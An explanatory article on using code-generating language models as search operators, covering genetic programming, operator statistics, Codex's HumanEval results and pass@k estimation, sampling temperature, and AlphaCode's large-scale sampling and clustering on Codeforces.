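# Code-generation models as search operators: from Codex and AlphaCode to program evolution

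## Programs, tests and search operators

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of computer programs that meet a given specification. The specification may be a written description of the task, example inputs with their outputs, or both. Many methods search for a program by proposing candidates, running and scoring them, and using the scores to decide where to search next. The step that proposes candidates is called the search operator. In genetic programming, which John Koza worked out at length in the early 1990s, the operator makes random edits to existing programs. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) replaced the random edits with a language model trained on code. Later systems have done the same on problems ranging from simulated walking robots to open questions in mathematics.

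### The space of programs

A standard keyboard can type 95 printable characters, so there are 95^100 possible texts of 100 characters, which is about three short lines of Python. That number has 198 digits. Almost none of these texts run as programs, and almost none of those that run do anything a person would want.

The search is hard because there are so many possible programs, and also because correct programs can be far apart and nearly correct ones are hard to recognize. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, the paper on DeepMind's contest-programming system, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) note that two correct solutions to one problem can look completely different, that it is hard to judge whether a faulty program is a useful start, and that changing one character can alter what a program does without making it crash. For example, the Python line `return a if a < b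 else b` returns the smaller of two numbers. With `>` in place of `<`, it still runs but returns the larger.

Neural networks are easier to adjust than programs because a small enough change to a network's weights changes its behaviour only a little. Researchers in genetic programming call the corresponding property of a program space locality, meaning that neighbouring programs have similar scores. Galván-López, McDermott and colleagues, in *Defining Locality in Genetic Programming to Predict Performance*, describe locality as a key indicator of how difficult a problem is for evolutionary search.

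### How a language model writes a program, and why a test helps

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol such as a bracket. Given all the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the program ends. A model trained on large collections of human code gives high probability to the tokens that programmers would plausibly write next, for instance after a comment describing a function and the line naming it. Each finished program is therefore a random sample, and a second call with the same prompt may produce a different one.

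The sampling temperature T controls how much the sampled programs differ from one another. The software divides each token's score s_i by T before applying the softmax, so token i has probability exp(s_i/T) / Σ_j exp(s_j/T). Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores 2 and 1. The first has a probability of 73% at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. Near zero, the model writes almost the same program every time, which doesn't help a search that needs many different candidates. A high temperature brings more variety but also more unlikely tokens, any one of which can break the program.

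Nothing in this procedure ensures that the program is correct, as Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly (2024) stress in *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model*. But a computer can test a program by running it, whereas a person has to read a summary or a translation to judge it. In a programming contest, a server runs each submission on hidden tests that cover edge cases and running time. A search can similarly use an evaluator, an automatic procedure that runs and scores each candidate, to separate good candidates from bad without a human reader. This makes it sensible to sample many programs and keep those that pass. Researchers measure this strategy by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all tests.

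The evaluator can be wrong too. Weak tests let through many false positives, which are incorrect programs that pass every test they are given. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) made random edits to a bubble sort, a simple sorting program. A little over a quarter of the edited programs passed ten tests of their output, but 84.8% passed when they only had to compile and run without crashing. So somewhat more than half of the edited programs ran without crashing but sorted incorrectly.

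### The evolutionary loop and its classical operators

An evolutionary search begins with a population of programs, which may be random or written by hand. The evaluator runs each program and gives it a score, called its fitness. A selection rule then chooses some programs as parents, usually favouring the fitter ones, and the operator makes new programs from them. The evaluator scores these children, the selection rule decides which programs make up the next population, and the loop repeats until a program is good enough or the budget runs out.

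Genetic programming traditionally stores a program as a tree, with functions at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. Mutation changes one parent, while crossover combines two or more. *Combining Genetic Programming and Particle Swarm Optimization to Simplify Rugged Landscapes Exploration* (2022) gives an example of each, in which neither operator uses information about what the expressions are for. Crossover cuts the trees for (x+5)/7 and 3/(2y) at random points and swaps the pieces below the cuts, which yields (x+5)/(2y) and 3/7. Mutation then replaces the 2y in the first of these with a randomly grown subtree, here the constant 8, which gives (x+5)/8.

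Two difficulties kept genetic programming from scaling to large programs. The first was that a person has to choose the building blocks before a run. *A genetic programming tutorial* sets out five preparatory steps, in which the person lists the variables, constants and functions that may occur in a program and specifies a fitness measure, the run's settings and a stopping rule. Poli's lecture slides from the University of Essex give the example of a robot that mops the floor, whose functions would be moving, turning and swishing the mop. With suitable operators, this restriction ensures that every tree is a syntactically valid program that runs. But evolution can use only what is on the list, whereas a human programmer can import a library or write a new subroutine. In 2022, Lehman and colleagues found no method that let genetic programming work at scale in ordinary programming languages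 without much tailoring to the problem.

The other difficulty was that most random edits did not improve the program. Schulte and colleagues deleted, copied and swapped statements or machine instructions in 22 programs. Of the edited versions, 36.8% still passed all their tests, but most of these were no better than the originals. They examined by hand 35 edits to a bubble sort that had passed its tests, and 22 of these changed only the whitespace in the output or some internal value that no longer mattered. A search needs edits that improve behaviour, and it often needs several of them at once.

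Lehman and colleagues tested how often random mutations could repair a short program that adds four bits and returns the sum modulo two. They planted up to five bugs in it: four misnamed variables and a modulus of three instead of two. The chance that a single mutation repaired everything fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and in 100,000 trials no mutation repaired all five. Selection could in principle help by keeping programs with fewer bugs, but on this kind of task those programs may not score any higher. A program that adds only some of the four bits, modulo two, gives the right answer on exactly half of the sixteen possible inputs, whichever bits it leaves out, so restoring a missing bit doesn't improve the score until all four are included.

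On small problems, genetic programming remained competitive with language models for some time. Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf (2021), in *Choose Your Programming Copilot*, found that genetic programming and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model, solved similar numbers of benchmark tasks, but that genetic programming could take days to find one solution, usually needed a hundred or more worked examples, and often produced bloated code. Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, repeated the comparison with GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. On 25 tasks, with 100 attempts at each, genetic programming solved 17 and GPT-4o solved 18 when its prompt included both a description and 200 examples. An attempt was either one reply from GPT-4o or one genetic programming run of up to 1,200 generations of 1,000 programs. Only genetic programming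 solved five of the tasks, each in at most 12 of its 100 runs.

Another weakness lies in selection rather than in the operator. If the fittest programs always have the most children, the population soon consists of near relatives of one early success, and the search stalls. Two general remedies recur in the systems that use language models. One is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user chooses a few traits, such as a robot's height and weight, and the algorithm divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell holds the best solution found so far with those traits. At each step, the algorithm picks a filled cell at random, varies its solution, measures the child's traits and fitness, and stores the child in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds something worse. A tall, slow robot therefore doesn't compete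 with a short, fast one, and its descendants may turn out to be the best short robots. Mouret (2018) points out in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that MAP-Elites needs a large number of evaluations.

The other remedy is to split the population into islands, subpopulations that evolve separately and exchange at most a few members from time to time. A mediocre program can then take over one island without taking over the rest, and different islands can explore different parts of the space.

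### The operator as a probability distribution

*Language Model Crossover* (Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) defines an operator as a random function that takes a set of parents and returns a child. This definition covers both random edits and language models. Such an operator amounts to a probability distribution over new programs, written q(y | X, c), which gives the chance of getting program y from the parents X and, for a language model, the prompt text c that surrounds them. The operator is a mutation if X contains one parent and a crossover if it contains several. If X is empty, the model writes from the task description alone.

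Liu, Huynh and van der Schaar (2025), in *Decision Tree Induction Through LLMs via Semantically-Aware Evolution*, show how the classical operators fit this scheme. Such an operator draws an edit (where to cut, what to insert) and applies it, so the probability of a child is the total probability of the edits that lead to it. The draw is typically uniform over all permitted edits, so most of the edits drawn are absurd. A language model instead draws from a distribution that depends on the text of the parents and on anything else in the prompt, such as the program's purpose, earlier scores or an instruction to change one part of it.

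As Hemberg and colleagues describe it, a model-based operator composes a prompt, sends it to the model, and checks that the reply is well formed. In their simple implementation, if the reply is malformed, the operator returns the parent unchanged. Nothing carries over from one prompt to the next, so any information from earlier in the search must reach the model through X and c. A well-formed reply may still leave the program's behavior unchanged. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a new version of (x0 * x1) + (1 - 0), and the model returns (x0 * x1) + 1, which is simpler but computes the same thing.

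An operator's usefulness depends on five properties of the distribution. The validity rate is the share of candidates that the software can apply and run. The chance of improvement per call is the probability that a candidate beats its parent. Step size is how much of the parent a call changes. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) measure it in *Mutation Without Variation* by counting the token insertions, deletions and substitutions between parent and child. Variety over many calls is how much the candidates differ from one another, and cost is the price of a call plus the evaluator's time.

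These can diverge within a single experiment. In *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models*, Brownlee, Callan and colleagues (2023) tried to speed up JCodec, a Java video library, using two kinds of random edit and GPT-3.5 Turbo with several prompts. Because the model was an early one, the comparison between operators is more informative than the absolute results. The table shows the results of a local search that gave each operator about 1,000 evaluations.

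| Operator | Edits tried | Compiled | Passed all tests | Ran faster | Best saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random copy, delete, replace or swap | 990 | 213 | 105 | 71 | 508 ms |
| Random insertion of break, continue or return | 948 | 414 | 264 | 136 | 313 ms |
| Model, medium prompt | 990 | 530 | 520 | 164 | 395 ms |
| Model, detailed prompt | 990 | 379 | 369 | 196 | 316 ms |
| Model, simple prompt | 990 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 176 ms |

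The medium prompt had the highest validity rate, 54%. The detailed prompt, which added an example of a useful change, had a lower validity rate but the best chance of improvement, 20% per edit against 7% for random copying and swapping. To find out why, Brownlee and colleagues examined a sequence of edits. With the detailed prompt, the model attempted a large rewrite almost at once, while with the medium prompt it approached the same rewrite gradually. The detailed prompt's steps were larger and failed more often. The best speed-up came from the random edits with the second-lowest validity rate. The simple prompt, which did not specify the format of the reply, was nearly useless, a result that reflects the software around the model more than the model's grasp of Java.

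The model's weakness was a lack of variety. When the group sampled edits at random instead of searching, 292 edits from the medium prompt passed the tests, but only 154 of them were distinct, while random copying and swapping gave 91 passing edits, of which 80 were distinct. The group also excluded 355 of the 1,000 replies to the medium prompt because they left the code syntactically equivalent to the original. Two years later, *LLM-Guided Genetic Improvement* (2025) still listed invalid code and edits without effect as common results of using a language model this way.

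The chance that a call produces an improvement determines how many calls the search needs on average. Suppose each call succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and let E be the average number of calls up to and including the first success. The search always makes at least one call. With probability 1 − p that call fails, and the search still needs E more calls on average. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

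The success rates that Hernandez and colleagues report for GPT-4o vary widely between tasks. With a description and examples in the prompt, the model solved a task based on the game Mastermind in 80 of 100 queries, or one success per 1.25 calls on average. It solved the Luhn task, a checksum of the kind used for card numbers, in 7 of 100, or one success per 14 calls. The number of calls a search needs can differ greatly from the average. If the probability of success per call, p, is 0.07, a search still has a 36% chance of finding nothing in 14 calls and a 3% chance of finding nothing in 50. Estimates of p are also imprecise when they rest on few successes. With 50 examples in the prompt instead of 200, the model solved the Luhn task only twice in 100 queries, which would put the average at 50 calls. If a model has no successes in 100 queries, p could be anything up to about 3%, so the result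 doesn't distinguish a task that needs 40 calls on average from one the model will never solve.

If a call to an operator and the evaluation of its output together cost C, and the call succeeds with probability p, each success costs C/p on average. A language model that costs ten times as much per call as a random edit still costs less per success if it is more than ten times as likely to succeed. This is the usual argument for using a language model as the operator. The argument is stronger when evaluation takes hours, because evaluation then accounts for most of C and the model's price matters little.

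The same arithmetic shows why a loop can help. Suppose a solution needs six changes, and a call has a 1/10 chance of getting each one right. If the chances are independent, a single call makes all six correctly one time in a million. A search that keeps each correct change and builds on it needs 10 calls per change on average, or 60 in all. This advantage depends on an evaluator whose score rises with each correct change, which is not the case for the parity program above. The advantage also shrinks if a model can make several matching changes in one call, because its chance of solving the problem in that call is then much better than one in a million, and plain sampling may be enough.

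## Codex: drawing many samples and keeping what passes

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) measured how well Codex, a family of OpenAI models that write Python, performed with plain sampling and no evolutionary loop.

### Training and the HumanEval problems

The group started from GPT, OpenAI's general language model, in sizes of up to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In May 2020 they collected 179 GB of Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They discarded files with very long lines, few letters and digits, or signs of automatic generation, which left 159 GB, and trained the models further on 100 billion tokens. Starting from GPT rather than an untrained network shortened training but didn't improve the result, possibly because there was so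 much code to learn from.

To test Codex, the group wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Each problem has a function's opening line, a description of what the function should do (its docstring), a reference solution and several unit tests, 7.7 on average. A unit test runs the function on a fixed input and checks the output. The model receives the opening line and the docstring and has to write the rest of the function. In an easy problem, it has to write a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. In a much harder one, it receives code that scrambles text by rotating each group of three characters and has to write the function that unscrambles it.

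The group wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already holds answers to many public ones. More than ten repositories contained solutions to Codeforces contest problems. The group graded programs by running them, since BLEU, a common measure of overlap with a reference text, often gave wrong programs higher scores than correct ones. Some of the code on GitHub is malicious and a model may generate similar code, so the tests ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocked almost all network connections.

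### One sample and a hundred

The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem, while GPT-3 solved none. With 100 samples per problem, Codex solved 70.2% according to the paper's abstract and 72.3% according to its full results table, which is the source of the numbers below. GPT-J is an open model trained on general text with a small share of code.

| Model | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples |
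|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 11.6% | 15.7% | 27.7% |
| Codex, 300 million | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
| Codex, 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 35.4% | 59.5% |
| Codex, 12 billion | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |

Codex's chance of solving a problem with one sample varied widely between problems. If it had been 28.8% on every problem, ten samples would have solved 97% of them instead of 46.8%. A single sample succeeded 90% of the time on the list problem and 0.5% of the time on the unscrambling problem. At 0.5%, the first success takes 200 samples on average, and a batch of 100 has a 39% chance of containing a correct program.

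The group then trained the models further on tasks that resembled HumanEval, and called the result Codex-S. They took about 10,000 problems from contest and interview-practice sites and about 40,000 functions from open-source projects, recording each function's inputs and outputs while the project's own tests ran. To remove ambiguous or impossible tasks, they had Codex attempt each one 100 times and dropped those it never solved. Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval's problems with one sample each, and 77.5% when it drew 100 samples per problem and the tests were used to select one that passed.

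Reaching 77.5% requires tests, and the same tests both pick the program and grade it. A programmer who uses a model for autocompletion usually has no tests ready, so Chen and colleagues tried to choose among the 100 samples without running them. The best method, which solved 44.5%, took the program with the highest mean log-probability, the average of the log-probabilities the model had assigned to its tokens. Using the sum instead of the mean could do slightly worse than picking at random. The sum falls with every added token, so it favours short programs. Choosing by mean log-probability therefore recovered about 7 of the roughly 40 points that 100 samples added, and the rest depended on running the code.

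A few tests can be enough to pick a correct program out of many samples. APPS contains harder problems in the style of programming contests, whose descriptions include three example inputs with their outputs. The group drew 1,000 programs per problem, kept those that passed the three examples, and graded one of the survivors on the hidden tests. This solved 22.8% of the introductory problems, compared with 4.1% for a single unfiltered sample and 25.0% when a problem counted as solved if any of the 1,000 programs was correct. On the competition problems the figures were 3.0%, 0.02% and 3.2%. On a further 2.6% of the competition problems, the best program gave no wrong answers but exceeded the three-second time limit.

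### Estimating pass@k

Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 programs per problem, counted the number c that passed, and used these counts to estimate pass@k for every k up to 100. This gives a less noisy result than the direct method of drawing k programs per problem and recording only whether any passes.

If one sample passes with probability p, then k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Replacing p with the observed share of passing samples, c/n, gives an estimate that is too low on average. This is because (1 − p)^k falls steeply when p is small and flattens as p grows, so the estimated chance of failure rises more when c/n is below p than it drops when c/n is equally far above p.

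The unbiased estimator uses the 200 samples differently. Pick any k of them. They are k independent draws, so the chance that all of them fail is exactly (1 − p)^k. This is true of every group of k, so the share of groups that contain no correct program also equals (1 − p)^k on average. Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k items from n. There are C(n, k) groups in all, and C(n − c, k) of them consist entirely of failures. The estimate for one problem is therefore

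pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

and the benchmark score is the average over all problems.

Suppose 2 of the 200 programs are correct and k is 100. A group of 100 contains neither correct program only if both are among the other 100. The chance of that is 100/200 × 99/199, or about 0.25, so the estimate is 0.75. The obvious formula gives 1 − 0.99^100, or about 0.63.

Both numbers may be wrong for this problem, since "unbiased" refers to the average over many repetitions. Take a problem where p is exactly 0.01, so that the true pass@100 is 0.63. A set of 200 samples contains no correct program about 13% of the time, one 27% of the time, two 27% of the time, and more otherwise. The unbiased estimator gives 0, 0.5 and 0.75 for none, one and two correct programs, and averages 0.63 over all cases. The obvious formula gives 0, 0.39 and 0.63, and averages 0.55. On a problem that the model solves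 half the time, both estimates of pass@100 are practically 1. The bias therefore affects the hard problems, for which drawing many samples is most useful.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, still gives this estimator as the usual way to compute pass@k. The estimator assumes independent samples, which plain sampling provides. In an evolutionary search, later prompts contain the results of earlier calls, so the samples aren't independent and the operator's pass@k doesn't give the success rate of the whole search.

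### The best temperature rises with the number of samples

Chen and colleagues also looked for the sampling temperature that gave the highest pass@k at each k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for one sample and 0.8 for a hundred. They attribute the increase to the greater variety of samples at higher temperatures, which helps because pass@k requires only one correct program.

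The best temperature can change with the number of samples k only because the benchmark averages over many problems and temperature changes p differently on each. On any single problem, 1 − (1 − p)^k increases with p for every k, so the temperature that is best for one sample is also best for a hundred. A low temperature concentrates the samples on the programs the model is most likely to generate, which raises p where those programs are correct and can bring it close to zero where they are wrong.

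Suppose a test has two problems. At a low temperature, the model solves the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.001. At a high temperature, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.05. With one sample per problem, the model solves an average of 45% of the problems at the low temperature and 28% at the high one. With 100 samples per problem, it is almost certain to solve the first problem at either temperature, but its chance of solving the second is about 10% at the low temperature and 99% at the high one.

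People use search mostly on problems of the second kind, where the model's most probable answer is wrong. A search operator should therefore usually run at a higher temperature than an assistant that answers once, up to the point where the extra broken programs cancel the gain. Codex-S did best at temperature 0 for one sample and 1 for a hundred, a larger difference than for Codex. Chen and colleagues suggest that the further training had narrowed the range of programs the model wrote, so it needed a higher temperature to produce the same variety.

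Many current models no longer let users set the temperature. Kadam reports that Anthropic's models from Claude Opus 4.7 onward return an error for any temperature other than the default, that OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 tells developers to omit the setting unless they have turned reasoning off, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon ignores it. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) lists 33 models without temperature control in a catalogue of 205. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the sampling procedure in such models as a component that the developer tunes along with the rest of the training. A search using one of these models has to get its variety from repeated calls and from changes to the prompt, such as different parent programs. Models with downloadable weights still let the user choose the temperature. DeepSeek recommends 0.5 to 0.7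 for its own, since lower settings lead to endless repetition and higher ones to incoherent text.

### Long descriptions and buggy prompts

Codex did much worse when a description asked for several operations in a row. Chen and colleagues wrote 13 simple text operations, such as converting the text to lowercase or removing every third character, each with a one-line description and one line of code. They chained these into longer tasks. Each added operation cut the pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three, whereas a human programmer who can chain two such operations can usually chain ten.

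The decline resembles the exponential drop that Lehman and colleagues found for random mutations as the number of planted bugs grew. A search could avoid it by adding one operation at a time, but only if its evaluator rewarded partial progress.

Codex also confused variables. One prompt asked for a function that adds 3 to y, subtracts 4 from both x and w, and then returns the product of x, y, z and w. Codex wrote a function that computed y + 3 and x − 4, ignored both results, and returned z times w. For x = 5, y = 1, z = 2 and w = 6, the correct answer is 16, but this function returns 12. It runs without an error, so only a test of its output would reject it. In other cases Codex called functions or used variables that didn't exist, and such programs lower an operator's validity rate.

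The most important finding for evolutionary search is about bugs in the prompt. A search operator almost always works from imperfect parents, because a perfect parent would end the search. Chen and colleagues took 30 HumanEval problems and wrote a solution to each with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error. These programs compiled and often ran, but gave wrong answers. They then tested Codex on 158 problems at temperature 0.2, placing three solved examples from other problems before each task, with either correct or buggy solutions.

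Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained buggy examples than when it contained correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Adding an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Because the same models did better after correct examples, Chen and colleagues conclude that they could write better code than they did after buggy ones. They attribute the gap to training, which taught Codex to continue a text as its source would have, and a file with bugs tends to contain more of them. They thought confusion from unfamiliar input was unlikely to explain much, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and the bugs in their examples were of common kinds.

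The buggy examples solved other problems, whereas a parent in a search is an attempt at the same problem. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) comes closer to that situation. Its models had to finish a partial program that contained a potential bug, and fewer than 5% of their test cases passed on each of the two datasets. This was harder than most searches, where a mutation operator can usually rewrite the faulty lines. Models can also reproduce bugs from their training data. In a case from *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), GPT-3.5 completed a piece of real code with the original programmer's mistake, even though the developers had later fixed it. Training data often contains both the faulty and the corrected version of a file, and a model may learn the faulty one.

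In SlopCodeBench, a 2026 benchmark, coding agents (models that edit files and run commands on their own) repeatedly extend their own earlier programs. According to Kadam's review, the structure of the code deteriorated in 77% of the runs. Instructions about quality made the first version cleaner but didn't slow the deterioration afterwards. The benchmark measures how the code is organised, so the results don't show that bugs multiply in the same way. They do suggest that a reminder in the prompt is a weak remedy for flaws in the parent program, as it was for Codex.

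### HumanEval since 2021

Current models score far higher than Codex did. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) already listed a best score of 95.1% on HumanEval. *Vibe Coding* (2026) puts the strongest models at or above 95% and attributes most of the remaining errors to faults in the problems. One sample from such a model thus solves more of HumanEval than Codex-S did with 100 samples per problem and the tests used to choose among them. The problems have been public since 2021, and Kadam thinks they have probably entered training data, which may explain part of the rise. The tests also cover too little to catch every wrong program.

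The same thing has happened on harder benchmarks. SWE-bench asks a model to fix reported bugs in real software projects. The best system solved 1.96% of the tasks in October 2023, and the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset, had reached 97% by September 2026. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that subset in February 2026 because of contamination and because some tests rejected correct solutions.

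Plain sampling has remained hard to beat as a use of extra model calls. Kadam compared ten techniques for improving code with a baseline that used the same number of calls to draw several programs and kept the one ranked highest by a scoring rule. On measures that the rule didn't optimise, such as code complexity and resistance to attacks, the baseline matched or beat planning, self-correction and a second model acting as reviewer in at least 13 of 16 comparisons. The scoring rule relied heavily on a code analyser, a program that looks for likely faults without running the code. With two of the models, the chosen programs passed fewer hidden tests as the number of samples grew.

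## AlphaCode: a million samples for one contest problem

With 1,000 samples per problem, Codex solved only about 3% of the competition problems in APPS. DeepMind's AlphaCode (Li et al., 2022) used the same strategy of sampling and testing on a much larger scale. For each problem, it generated up to a million programs, discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem description, and submitted at most ten of the rest.

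The problems came from Codeforces, a website whose weekly contests attract tens of thousands of people. Contestants usually get five to ten problems and about three hours. They can run a program on the examples as often as they like, but each submission that fails the hidden tests carries a penalty. The median problem description has 1,628 characters and the median solution has 606, both about four times the HumanEval medians.

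Contest problems also leave the programmer to find a method. One of them, Backspace, asks whether a person typing the text s can end up with the text t by pressing backspace instead of some of the letters. Both texts can have 100,000 letters, so trying every combination of key presses would take far too long. A fast program compares the two texts from the end. Where the letters match, it moves one letter to the left in both. Where they differ, the person must have pressed backspace instead of typing that letter of s, which also deleted the letter before it, so the program skips two letters of s. AlphaCode found this solution, although the problem description gives no hint of it.

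To imitate the penalty for wrong submissions, Li and colleagues measured 10@k, the share of problems solved when the system draws k programs but may submit only ten of them. The system can use the example tests, but not the hidden tests, to choose the ten. Pass@k allows all k programs to be submitted, so it is an upper limit for 10@k.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

In the first of AlphaCode's two training stages, pre-training, the models learned to continue code files from GitHub. The files came from a snapshot of 14 July 2021 and totaled 715 GB in a dozen languages, of which C++ made up 41% and Python 8%. The group trained models of five sizes, from 300 million to 41 billion parameters, and stopped training the largest early for lack of computing power.

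To fine-tune the models to turn problem descriptions into programs, the group built CodeContests, a dataset with 13,328 training problems and an average of more than 900 human submissions for each. Many of the submissions were wrong. To make use of them, the group added a line to each problem description stating whether the submission that followed was correct, and always put the label for a correct solution in the prompt when sampling. Together with a second training task, predicting whether a submission was correct, this raised the solve rate of a model with 1.1 billion parameters from 6.8% to 10.6% at 1,000 samples per problem, but only from 22.4% to 23.2% at a million. An instruction to write correct code had barely helped Codex, but Codex had not been trained on millions of correct and incorrect programs labeled this way.

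In a second change, Li and colleagues gave more weight in training to tokens to which the model already assigned high probability, so that it concentrated on the kinds of solution it could write well. Ordinary training pushes a model to give some probability to every human solution in the data, but a contest requires only one that works. As fine-tuning went on, the model became worse at predicting unseen human programs but kept solving more problems, so a model's accuracy in predicting human code is a poor guide to its value as a search operator.

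The group split the data strictly by date. All training data was public by 14 July 2021. The validation problems, which they used to tune the system, appeared between 15 July and 20 September, and the test problems came later. To check the effect of a looser split, they took one solution from each training problem and submitted it to the validation problems. These solutions solved 4.1% of the validation problems under a random split, presumably because some problems were near-duplicates, and none under the split by date.

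### Forcing variety

AlphaCode generates every sample from the task description alone. No program is the parent of another, and the model never receives the results of its earlier attempts. A million samples therefore help only if they differ, so the AlphaCode team varied the prompt to diversify them.

Half the prompts asked for C++ and half for Python. Each also included a difficulty rating between 800 and 3500 and a set of topic tags, such as "greedy" or "number theory". Codeforces publishes the true ratings and tags only after a contest, so the group drew both at random for every sample.

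The tags changed which algorithms the model wrote. In the problem "Gregor and Cryptography", the program receives a prime P and must find two different numbers, from 2 up to P, that leave the same remainder when they divide P. For any prime of at least 5, the numbers 2 and P − 1 work because both leave remainder 1. With the tag "number theory", 29 of 2,048 samples were correct, and 12 of those printed the answer without searching. With the tag "brute force", 9 were correct, and 3 of those printed the answer without searching.

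The tags could help by hinting at the right method or by making the samples more varied. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues drew 1,024 samples per problem from the 1.1-billion-parameter model in three ways. The solve rate was 13.5% with new random tags for every sample, 13.3% with the problem's true tags, and 11.9% with one random set of tags for all of a problem's samples. Varying the tags across samples therefore helped at least as much as supplying the correct ones.

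The group also sampled at a temperature of 0.25. This looks low compared with the best settings for Codex, but they had already divided the scores by 0.2 during fine-tuning. Dividing by 0.25 when sampling is equivalent to applying a temperature of 1.25 to the distribution the model had learned, so the samples were somewhat more varied than that distribution. The exact temperature made little difference within a wide range.

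Drawing a million samples also requires a fast operator. The group changed the network so that parts of it shared intermediate results, which saved memory. With this change, the 1.1-billion-parameter model generated 4.74 programs per second on one Google TPU chip, compared with 0.37 for the standard design, and solved about as many problems. At these speeds, a million programs take 59 chip-hours instead of 750.

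### From a million programs to ten

Most of AlphaCode's programs were syntactically valid but wrong. In samples from the 9-billion-parameter model, 89.5% of the Python programs and 61.6% of the C++ programs had no syntax errors, but running the programs on the example tests removed about 99% of them. For the largest model, 0.73% of samples passed, an average of about 7,300 per million, though the rate varied widely between problems. At least one sample passed the examples on 92% of the validation problems, but AlphaCode solved only about a third of the problems, so passing the examples did not prove that a program was correct.

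Many of the surviving programs behave the same way despite having different code, so submitting ten equivalent ones would waste nine attempts. The group therefore trained a second model to write test inputs from a problem description. They ran up to 8,192 of the surviving programs on 50 such inputs and clustered programs with identical outputs. This doesn't require correct answers because it only compares the programs with each other. Some of the inputs broke the rules of the problem but could still reveal differences between programs.

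AlphaCode then submitted one program from the largest cluster, one from the next largest, and so on. Li and colleagues found that this order worked best, and suggest this is because programs can be wrong in many ways, while correct programs tend to behave alike. Suppose that 1,000 programs pass the examples, 100 of them are correct, and no more than 40 of the others make the same mistake. The correct programs then form the largest cluster, and the first submission solves the problem. Ten programs picked at random from the 1,000 would all be wrong 35% of the time.

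The rule can fail in several ways. If many programs share the same misreading of the problem, their cluster comes first and uses up a submission. If only 5 of the 1,000 programs are correct, more than ten wrong clusters may be larger, and AlphaCode will then submit no correct program, whereas ten random picks would have a 5% chance of including one. The generated inputs may also miss the case on which a wrong program fails, which puts it in the same cluster as correct programs. Still, clustering raised the largest model's solve rate by 2 to 4 percentage points at every sample size.

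### Results on Codeforces

The group tested AlphaCode on all ten Codeforces contests of December 2021 that had more than 5,000 participants. They simulated running 7,500 TPU chips for the length of each contest and submitted the programs to the site's judge after the contest ended. On average, 54.3% of participants did better, which puts AlphaCode slightly below the median. It used 2.4 submissions per solved problem.

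AlphaCode's ranking depends on when it is assumed to have found each solution, because contestants lose points for solving problems late. It would have ranked behind 48.4% of participants if it had found each solution as early as possible, and behind 77.2% if as late as possible. AlphaCode also had a slight advantage on problems with several right answers, because the researchers replaced the official example output with the one that human solutions most often gave. This affected about five of the problems it solved.

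Li and colleagues used the ten results to estimate AlphaCode's Codeforces rating at 1238, higher than that of 72% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months. This looks better than the average ranking, perhaps because stronger competitors enter more contests and so make up more of the field in each one.

### What ten times as many samples buy

The table shows the share of the 117 validation problems that each model solved with ten submissions. The upper rows come from an experiment on pre-training. All the models in it had 1.1 billion parameters and the same fine-tuning, except that the model pre-trained only on Python was also fine-tuned only on Python and wrote only Python.

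| Model | 1,000 samples | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion, no pre-training | 4.5% | 7.0% | 10.5% | – |
| 1.1 billion, pre-trained on Python code | 5.8% | 11.1% | 15.5% | – |
| 1.1 billion, pre-trained mostly on ordinary text | 9.7% | 16.1% | 21.2% | – |
| 1.1 billion, pre-trained on all GitHub code | 12.4% | 17.3% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| 9 billion | 16.9% | 22.6% | 27.1% | 30.1% |
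| 41 billion | 16.9% | 23.9% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 41 billion, with clustering | 21.0% | 26.2% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

The best system, in the last row, gained 5 to 6 percentage points from each of the first two tenfold increases in samples and 2.4 from the third. AlphaCode had to write about 170,000 more programs for each additional problem it solved when going from 1,000 to 10,000 samples per problem, and 37.5 million more when going from 100,000 to a million.

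AlphaCode's solve rate rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) reports the same pattern for other models. On CodeContests, the pass@k of Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000.

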